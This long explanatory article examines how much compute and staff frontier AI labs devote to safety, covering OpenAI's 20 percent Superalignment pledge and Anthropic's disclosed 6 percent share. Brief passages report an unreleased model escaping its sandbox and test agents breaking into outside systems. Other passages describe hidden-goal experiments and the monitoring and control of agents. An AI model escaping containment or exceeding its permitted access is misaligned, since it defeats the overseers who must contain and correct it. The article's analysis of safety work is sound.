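# Is AI safety research wasted or essential? The argument over how much compute and staff AI labs should give to alignment

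## What a lab's compute is used for and how much goes to safety

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through accidents, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers never intended. Much of it takes place inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs have a limited number of specialised chips and researchers, so any they assign to safety are unavailable for serving customers or developing the next, stronger model.

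The field has disagreed about how much compute should go to safety since at least July 2023, when OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to the problem. One camp thinks most of this spending is wasted and slows useful products to guard against speculative dangers. Another thinks everything else depends on this investment and accuses the labs of underfunding it. A third agrees about the danger but doubts that a lab can make the technology safe at any budget. Until September 2026, outsiders had little information about how much compute labs gave to safety.

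Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, and analysts measure it in chips, chip-hours, arithmetic operations or money. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Safety work includes alignment research, the safety training of products, testing, monitoring and security. Capability research is meant to make models more capable, whatever its effect on safety. The safety share is the fraction of a lab's compute or staff that goes to safety work, and its size depends on what analysts count and what total they divide by.

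### Three uses for the same chips

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that splits a committed stock of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers is mostly inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Capability research covers the experiments, data preparation and training runs that lead to a stronger model. Safety research uses chips in much the same way, to train models, run them and measure what they do, but it addresses different questions. The hardware is largely interchangeable, so the same chip can serve customers during the day and run experiments at night.

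Leading AI labs have large and fast-growing supplies of compute. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, up from around 400,000 a year earlier. OpenAI has since committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

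Compute remains scarce despite this growth because demand has grown faster. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which summarises their piece, labels it informal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) similarly concluded in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even at record levels of investment. A lab facing a shortage cannot quickly get more compute, so its supply is close to fixed in any given month. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a company must book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use.

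The opportunity cost of a safety experiment is the value of the best alternative use of the same chips. An experiment that occupies 1,000 H100s for a week uses 168,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $250,000 to $500,000 at the rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Epoch AI's analysts assume. But the lab has already committed to that rent, whatever it runs on the chips, so the experiment only takes away the chance to use them for something else. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, that Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025 on about $2.7 billion of inference compute, or $1.67 of revenue for each dollar of inference. At that rate, the same chip time would have brought in roughly $420,000 to $840,000 from customers.

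That calculation assumes that customers were waiting and that the last thousand chips earn as much as the average thousand. The cost of an experiment depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. If they would have stood idle, it costs almost nothing. If they would have gone to capability research, the loss is a somewhat later or weaker model, which nobody can price with much confidence. The same problem applies to staff, since a good engineer working on a monitoring system isn't working on the product.

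### How the money divides between research and customers

Labs do not regularly report how they use their chips. Epoch AI has compiled figures for four companies that separate research and development (R&D) compute from inference. Two of the four, MiniMax and Z.ai, are much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their costs when they went public in January 2026.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D as a share of the two |
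|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese figures are the most reliable because they come from listing documents. The OpenAI row rests on papers that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw, so its last quarter is a projection. Those papers put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the research figure. It then added the two figures together because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own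 products. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used projections and a profit margin that The Information had reported, and it calls the result somewhat speculative.

Even with that much uncertainty, every row shows labs spending more on research than on serving customers in these years. Research's share may be falling. A separate projection by Epoch AI has OpenAI's R&D compute rising to about $9 billion in 2025, and press reports put its whole cloud bill that year at $16 billion. If both numbers are right, research fell from about three quarters of the total to a little over half in one year. However, the numbers come from different sources, so the trend may not be reliable.

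People often picture R&D compute as one giant training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, show how far off that is. For MiniMax and Z.ai they took the disclosed R&D bill and matched it to the models each company released one quarter later, to allow for the lag between training and release. They then estimated the cost of the final run behind each model, meaning the run that produced the released version:

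cost = operations ÷ (the chip's peak operations per second × the fraction of that peak in use × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Because neither the fraction nor the price is known exactly, Denain and Wu ran their calculation with 50,000 random combinations, varying the fraction from about 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training and the price from $1.50 to $3.00. They estimated that final training runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. A similar earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 percent, or roughly $500 million of $5 billion. Most of the rest went to smaller trial runs, generating synthetic data, and models that the companies never released.

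MiniMax's higher ratio comes in large part from one family of video models. Without that family, the ratio drops to about 12 percent, though Denain and Wu consider that a lower bound because they could not also remove the video models' experiments from the total.

This means that a safety team asking for chips seldom asks a lab to stop its flagship training run. The team competes instead with the thousands of experiments that make up the other 90 percent, whose individual value is uncertain and whose owners each believe theirs is the promising one. A lab can find chips for safety more easily because it doesn't have to cancel any single project, but it can also take them back more easily without anyone outside noticing.

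Denain and Wu warn that the share of compute a lab reports for each activity depends on whether it measures compute in dollars or arithmetic operations. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs, and some jobs crash, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. Final runs would therefore make up a larger share when measured in operations. Safety's share would be smaller, because much safety research also consists of small experiments.

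### Four activities under one name

Epoch AI's figures do not list safety separately. A separate figure would be hard to produce because "safety" covers at least four activities that differ in what they produce and how much compute they need.

Alignment research produces knowledge. For example, a team might train a small model to hold a hidden goal, then test whether colleagues who do not know the goal can find it with their methods. If a method works, other people can use it on other models. The compute needed ranges from a handful of chips to repeated use of the lab's best model. As with any research, it is uncertain whether the work will produce useful results.

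Safety training improves a product. Engineers train the model on dangerous requests paired with the answers it should give, or repeatedly reward acceptable answers and penalise bad ones, until its behaviour changes. They mostly use existing methods. A lab does this for every model it sells, whatever its managers believe about long-term danger, because customers will not pay for a model that embarrasses them.

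Before a release, testers give the finished model tasks meant to show what it can do, such as breaking into a network or helping a novice with a weapon, and how it behaves when there are no signs that it is being watched. The tests don't change the model, but they give managers grounds to release it, restrict it or hold it back.

Monitoring and security protect a model already in use. Small models called classifiers read traffic and flag or block misuse, while security staff guard the model's files against theft. Labs now also monitor the AI systems they use internally. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Agents are models that work through long tasks with software tools. Anthropic screens every action before it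 happens. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the screen blocked about one in 47,000.

Screening on that scale uses a lot of compute. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. A lab that doubles its customers or its agents has to roughly double its monitoring, so its safety spending rises even if nobody has learned anything new about alignment.

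An invented lab with 100,000 chips shows how far the answer can move. The last column adds the safety activities one after another.

| Use | Chips | Safety share if the count stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40,000 | |
| Capability research | 40,000 | |
| Alignment research | 1,000 | 1% |
| Safety training of products | 4,000 | 5% |
| Testing before release | 3,000 | 8% |
| Monitoring and security | 12,000 | 20% |

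The lab can truthfully say that a fifth of its compute goes to safety. That share falls to 8 percent if monitoring is excluded as a running cost, and to 1 percent if only work that produces new knowledge counts. The monitoring figure is plausible, since using 12,000 chips to monitor the 80,000 in the first two rows is an overhead of 15 percent, less than the figure OpenAI gave.

A lab's safety share depends on the total used as well as on which activities count as safety. Suppose the same lab leaves out the chips used for customers and monitoring and divides by the remaining 48,000. Alignment research doubles to about 2 percent, and the figure that was 8 percent becomes almost 17, although the lab uses its chips exactly as before. When two people quote different safety shares for one company, it helps to check which total each used before deciding which of them is wrong.

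Work that improves both safety and capability is harder to classify. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log every workload and publish the totals. Their scheme would count any compute with a positive effect on capability as capability compute, even if it also helps safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

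The rule suits its purpose of checking that a lab has slowed down, because it makes capability research hard to hide. But it will understate how much effort goes to safety. In a hypothetical example of the scheme, non-capability research takes 4 percent of a lab's compute and classifiers that look for misuse take another 4 percent, while capability research takes 64 percent. Idle chips take 7 percent, nearly as much as the two safety items combined. As a share of R&D compute alone, non-capability research is 6 percent.

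### Attempts to count from outside

Because labs did not disclose their compute figures, outsiders counted the papers, people and blog posts they could see. Each is a flawed proxy for compute, for a different reason.

The oldest of these counts comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, whose results Semafor reported. The observatory's researchers searched the metadata of 260 million scholarly articles and found that 2 percent of AI research was about safety. Of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, 5 percent, or about 8,600, were about safety. For China, the share was 1 percent. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022.

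The 2 percent figure covers the whole scholarly field, universities included, in a period that had almost ended when ChatGPT appeared, though people still quote it as if it described the labs. OpenAI did not register as a major contributor. The definition of safety research was also broad. It included subjects such as bias and relied on a judgement about what experts would consider highly relevant. The figure is good evidence that safety was a small subject in academic AI around 2020, but it is almost no help in estimating how a company divides its chips in 2026.

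In March 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint reported that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked on safety, or about 3.4 percent. The labs had declined to give the columnist staff numbers, so the count came from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources.

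Glass.ai counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary safety fellows, and participants in bug bounties, who are outsiders paid for each flaw they report. Including bug bounty participants seems inconsistent with a column that describes the 373 as working full time. Glass.ai also counted people working on product safety, such as keeping chatbots from sending users into psychosis, so the number doing alignment research must be smaller than 373.

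The crawl could also have undercounted, because it could find only people whose public traces mention safety, and the column grants that it probably missed relevant staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic said that all its key teams work on safety and that Glass.ai's count of 119 people there "materially understates" the real number. The objection is plausible, since an engineer who spends half of each week on safety training may never mention safety on a profile. It would be stronger if any of the three companies had given its own number, but none did. If Glass.ai missed two safety workers for every one it found, their share of staff would still be only about 10 percent.

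Headcount is also a weak guide to results. The same columnist complains that labs staff their good causes too thinly, citing two examples. One person was the primary author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how its model Claude should behave, and a core team of about a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding. But the protein work won a Nobel Prize. A dozen people with the right problem and enough chips can accomplish a great deal, which is a reason to look at compute as well as headcount.

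*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke gave only the titles to a Google language model, which estimated how likely each item was to concern safety, capability or something else. He rounded each estimate to a yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind. To his surprise, it had been falling steadily at Anthropic, and he concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly reflected 2023.

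Comments on the cross-posted version weakened that conclusion. One reader pointed out that much of Anthropic's safety research appears on a separate alignment blog that the program never visited, and Finke agreed that he would have to redo the count. Another raised the more serious objection that frontier labs publish safety research but rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable, so any count of publications overstates safety's share of the whole. Google DeepMind also publishes a good deal of science unrelated to its language models, which inflates the non-safety count.

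These errors bias the result in different directions, and nobody outside the companies can work out their net effect. Finke described his result as an accurate measurement of a variable with a doubtful connection to the thing of interest, and he noted that the companies' error margins overlapped or nearly did. The trends may still reflect something about what each company wants to be seen doing.

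### The first published share of compute

For three years after OpenAI's promise, no frontier lab was known to have published the share of its compute that went to safety. Anthropic did so on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covered how much research AI now performs, how the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Soni reported that in one sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 percent.

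Anthropic called both figures conservative because it had classed as capability any compute that served safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen's stricter rule would disqualify any work that improved capability, so it would give Anthropic the same safety share or a lower one. Anthropic also cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. This suggests that safety could well make up a larger share of a lab's staff than of its compute.

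The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. If Anthropic still divided its chips in July 2026 roughly as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, with 60 percent for research, safety research would get about 3.6 percent of all its compute, though the split may well have changed since then. With a quarterly compute bill of nearly $10 billion, that share would be worth about $350 million a quarter, compared with the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. When total compute quadruples every year, a small share can support far more safety research than a large share did three years earlier, which people who argue about percentages tend to forget. Others think the percentage is the right thing to watch because the compute used for capabilities has grown just as fast.

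The disclosure covers only one week, and the company did the measuring itself, though it says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. The disclosure is also easy to misread. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". But the figure was a share of research compute, not all compute, and it covered safety work in general, not just monitoring, which is the part that produces the least new knowledge. Readers of that article and readers of Soni's would come away with different beliefs about the same measurement.

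No other frontier lab is known to have published a measured share. The 20 percent that OpenAI announced in 2023 was a promise.

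## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI made that promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced its new Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team focused on superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning such systems.

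OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to supervise a model, and people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. To get there, it would train models using other AI systems to evaluate answers too difficult for people to check. It would then automatically search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

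OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the alignment problem. The phrase "to date" limits the pledge to compute secured by July 2023, so the amount doesn't grow with the company. The announcement gave no schedule within the four years. OpenAI described the new team as its main research bet but said it expected "many teams to contribute".

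OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, but was less clear about the timing. It said the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, bias and disinformation.

The words "to date" limited the promise, but they were easy to miss. The South China Morning Post's headline was about the mission using a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Most people would take that to mean a fifth of all the compute the company had each year, which is a far larger promise.

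### The team's requests for chips

The Superalignment team lasted just over ten months. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. His sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reset its compute budget every quarter, and the team's allocation was always far below the promised level. Researchers who needed more chips between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

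The team still produced some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

His sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. If that account is right, the team may have lost compute because of office politics. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would suggest that OpenAI's leaders probably never meant to hand over much, at least in the first year.

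They all spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. They had reason to resent the refusals, and they may not have known what other teams were spending on related work. But OODA Loop carried a similar account from a person on the team, who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

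Leike, who resigned on 17 May 2024, within days of Sutskever, complained under his own name that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that for some months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. His statement is good evidence that the team was short of compute by the end, but he gave no figures, so it doesn't show how far the team's allocation fell short of the pledge.

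OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Palazzolo reported for The Information that the company's research team had absorbed Superalignment. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), Google and Meta had also spread safety staff around their organisations, and all the companies argued that safety work should happen everywhere rather than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety work and a say in management decisions. The critics seem right about compute in particular. A company that budgets chips by team can see at once how much a dedicated safety team receives, but after its members move to other teams, someone has to decide which of their new projects count as safety work.

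Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They stressed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theories about making much more powerful ones safe. Such testing may well be useful, but OpenAI had promised the compute for work on the safety of those more powerful future models.

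### A promise to the whole company

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" (U.S. Senate, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage safety research did receive. The senators cited the original announcement in a footnote, but their question left out the words "secured to date" and referred to AI safety instead of superintelligence alignment, which made it easier for OpenAI to answer yes.

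Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered yes on 31 July, writing that the company would uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not just for one team. The next day Altman posted that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", according to the text NDTV reproduced.

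Altman's post did not quite match OpenAI's original announcement. OpenAI can fairly claim that it never reserved the compute for one team, since it said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement limited the compute to superintelligence alignment and listed the safety of current products as separate work. Altman's post dropped that limit, which made the pledge easier to meet. It also dropped the restriction to compute already secured, which Kwon's letter had kept, so a reader would again think OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute.

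By then OpenAI had fewer people who could have used the chips for their original purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company (Fortune, 2024).

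OpenAI has since closed other teams whose names suggest a link to the pledge, including its Mission Alignment team, whose closure became news in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Ftrain quotes TechCrunch, which described the team as explaining this mission to the public and to employees. The team was not the successor to Superalignment, and seven people working on communications would have needed few chips, so its closure is little help in judging the pledge.

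The end of the Preparedness team in August 2026 matters more, because that team watched for catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, says that OpenAI reassigned the team's duties to other groups. The change may have weakened oversight, but it doesn't show that safety work lost compute.

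### How many chips the promise covered

OpenAI never said how many chips made up 20 percent of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.743 million at the end of 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 total would be equivalent to 20,600 H100s. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the last year.

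| Reading of the pledge | Chips in use for safety | Share of fleet, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has | 20,600, rising to 77,200 and then 348,600 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet, in every year | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet, spread over four years | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

By the end of 2025, the largest figure is almost 68 times the smallest. If OpenAI gave 1 percent of its 2023 fleet in each of the first three years, it would owe 17 percent in the fourth. That is about 17,500 chips, or 1 percent of the chips it had at the end of 2025.

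The middle row is the most natural reading of the announcement. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that much compute would cost about $270 million to $540 million a year. This was a large sum for OpenAI in 2023, but it is about 1 percent or less of the company's $50 billion compute budget for 2026.

These numbers are only an illustration. Epoch AI's first figure is for December 2023, almost six months after the announcement. If the fleet was already quadrupling every year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI had only about half as many chips in July, and the counts in the last two rows should be halved. The pledge could also have been larger than the table shows, because OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware and "secured" presumably means the compute in its contracts, some of it for later delivery. If by July 2023 it had already signed for everything it would be using at the end of 2024, a fifth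 would be 77,200 chips, or 4.4 percent of the 2025 fleet. No plausible reading of "to date" brings the pledge close to a fifth of OpenAI's present compute.

A New Yorker investigation of Altman, published in April 2026, reported how much compute the team received. According to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, Superalignment got 1 to 2 percent. The summary doesn't specify which total or which months the percentage refers to, which matters a lot when the fleet is growing fourfold a year. If it refers to the fleet at the end of 2023, it would be about 1,000 to 2,100 chips. That is at most a tenth of 20,600, and well under half of the 5,150 that an even spread over four years would have required. It would fit a schedule that left most of the compute for the last year, but if OpenAI had such a schedule, it apparently never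 told the team.

### Broken promise or loose wording

The argument that OpenAI broke its promise depends on what people inside and outside the company could reasonably expect. OpenAI announced the team and a fifth of its compute in the same sentence, and used both to recruit researchers. It then refused the team's requests, closed it within a year, and told the Senate that the compute had not been for that team alone. On this view, compute that arrives in 2027 cannot replace compute in 2023, because the researchers who needed it have left and the work they would have done is years late. Nor can a team plan around an allocation that managers can postpone until the final year without telling it.

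OpenAI's defenders can point out that the four years aren't over. The original plan also gives some support to late spending, since the "vast amounts of compute" were for use after the team had built an automated researcher. The promised amount is now small enough that OpenAI may have passed it without trying. If research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, the company could reach 20,600 chips by giving safety 2.4 percent of that half. At 6 percent, the share Anthropic measured for itself in July 2026, safety would get about 52,000 chips. OpenAI also says it continues to do alignment research in-house, and it has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research.

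More recent spending strengthens this defence if all safety work counts. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The 20 percent monitoring overhead that Constantin reported that month is a share of the compute that OpenAI monitors, and is unrelated to the 20 percent pledged in 2023. At that rate, monitoring the work of 103,000 chips takes another 20,600. OpenAI could meet the company-wide version of its pledge by monitoring about 6 percent of its 2025 fleet, without running any experiments on how to align a superintelligence.

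The evidence favours the critics on what happened to the team. Nobody has publicly given a figure that contradicts the reports, and OpenAI has not explained the refusals. It is still unclear whether the company will have broken the literal pledge by July 2027. OpenAI claims that it meant all safety work from the start, but this is hard to reconcile with its own announcement, and its defence is much weaker without that claim.

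OpenAI's records could settle most of this. The contracts in force on 5 July 2023 would show how much compute it had secured. A schedule from that summer would be especially valuable because it would predate the argument over the pledge. If the schedule gave the team 5 percent in the first year, OpenAI broke it by refusing the team's requests. If it left nearly all the compute until the fourth year, OpenAI followed the schedule but should have disclosed it. The quarterly budgets and rejected flex requests would show what the team asked for and why executives refused. For the years since, only usage logs labelled by project could distinguish compute used for alignment research from compute used for safety training, testing and monitoring, and any rule that set a minimum share would depend on the same logs.

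Outsiders may soon see more of OpenAI's internal material, though perhaps not these records. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's list of what they may see includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, but does not mention compute budgets.

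## Arguments that safety research is a waste

OpenAI's Superalignment team never got its chips, and whether that matters depends on what the team could have achieved with them. Some critics doubt that such work deserves the compute because they think AI isn't dangerous enough to justify it. Others think AI is too dangerous for any safety budget to help.

Almost everyone in the first group accepts some spending on safety. They mostly accept testing, security and product safeguards, but object to alignment research aimed at systems that might one day overpower people. This research is a small part of the budget. In the hypothetical lab in the first section, it used 1,000 of the 20,000 safety chips.

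### Danger without evidence

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now runs a company called AMI Labs, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain, called such fears "much more science fiction than science" in a television interview on 17 September, according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. He told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, and he hasn't changed his mind in the three years since, though models have become much stronger. He accepts that AI brings risks, including in cybersecurity, and wants the industry to work on "practical engineering problems".

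By this argument, a lab should use its scarce compute to address harms it has evidence for, rather than extinction, for which it has only hypothetical scenarios.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but more observation could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different because no measurement today can show whether one will start in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment, where an AI system pursues the wrong goals with disastrous results, as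 a speculative risk like the asteroid.

But astronomers resolved the doubt about YR4 by observing it with telescopes. If research can show whether a catastrophic risk is real, that is a reason to fund the research. Narayanan and Kapoor agree on this point and call for more funding for research on AI risks, though they want it to cover neglected questions, such as how criminals actually use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual way of deciding how much to spend, which is to multiply the size of a disaster by its probability. Suppose a lab spends $1.4 billion a year on safety research, roughly what Anthropic's published share implied, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The research pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 70,000, which looks easy to achieve. They object that nobody has a basis for any such probability, because there are no similar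 events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates therefore differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that the calculation can't settle the size of a budget, but it also can't show that the budget should be zero. Someone who calls the research a waste is also guessing at that probability.

### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger argument is that society will probably have years to find AI's problems and deal with them through existing means, such as safety regulation and financial controls. They think AI does good or harm mainly when people put it to use, and that organisations test a new technology on small matters before they trust it with large ones. A system that misunderstands its orders would therefore fail those early tests.

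"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of anything important. An AI that pretends to behave well is a harder case, but the paper calls deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one" and expects better AI to help detect it. As evidence of slow adoption, the paper cites about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

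AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these examples come from unusually cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. The group, which forecasts rapid AI progress, also thinks the labs are the most important adopters because they use their own models to develop the next ones, face little regulation, and don't have to start with low-stakes uses. Problems at the labs could arise before any of the public tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

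Events in 2026 partly supported this reply. Within a few months, several labs disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, before any customer was involved. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, had already told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement.

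They now recommend spending the next dollar on control instead of alignment. Control restricts what an agent can do, whatever its goals, through measures outside the model such as closed test environments, limited permissions and monitoring. They think alignment has received by far the most attention and money. A lab that took their advice would shift chips from alignment to control within its safety budget, and might well enlarge that budget, since they say control will keep up with stronger agents only if companies invest enough. AI Futures Project rejects the idea that control can suffice without alignment. The two sides disagree about how to divide safety money, but neither thinks it is wasted.

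### Research that may not transfer

A lab can run experiments only on models it has. If future dangerous systems work differently, methods developed on today's models may be useless by the time anyone needs them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about foresight in general. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

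LeCun's view of the technology supports this worry. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that language models, the basis of nearly all current AI products, don't understand the physical world well enough, and that robots will need a completely new kind of AI system, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. If he is right, most of the alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic concerns a design that will be replaced.

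At the same event, however, LeCun argued that nobody need fear a sudden superhuman AI because progress is gradual. These two claims are in tension. If progress is gradual, each generation resembles the one before, and researchers can carry their methods forward and repair them as they go. Old methods may fail if a completely new design takes over, but then there is also less reason to expect no surprises.

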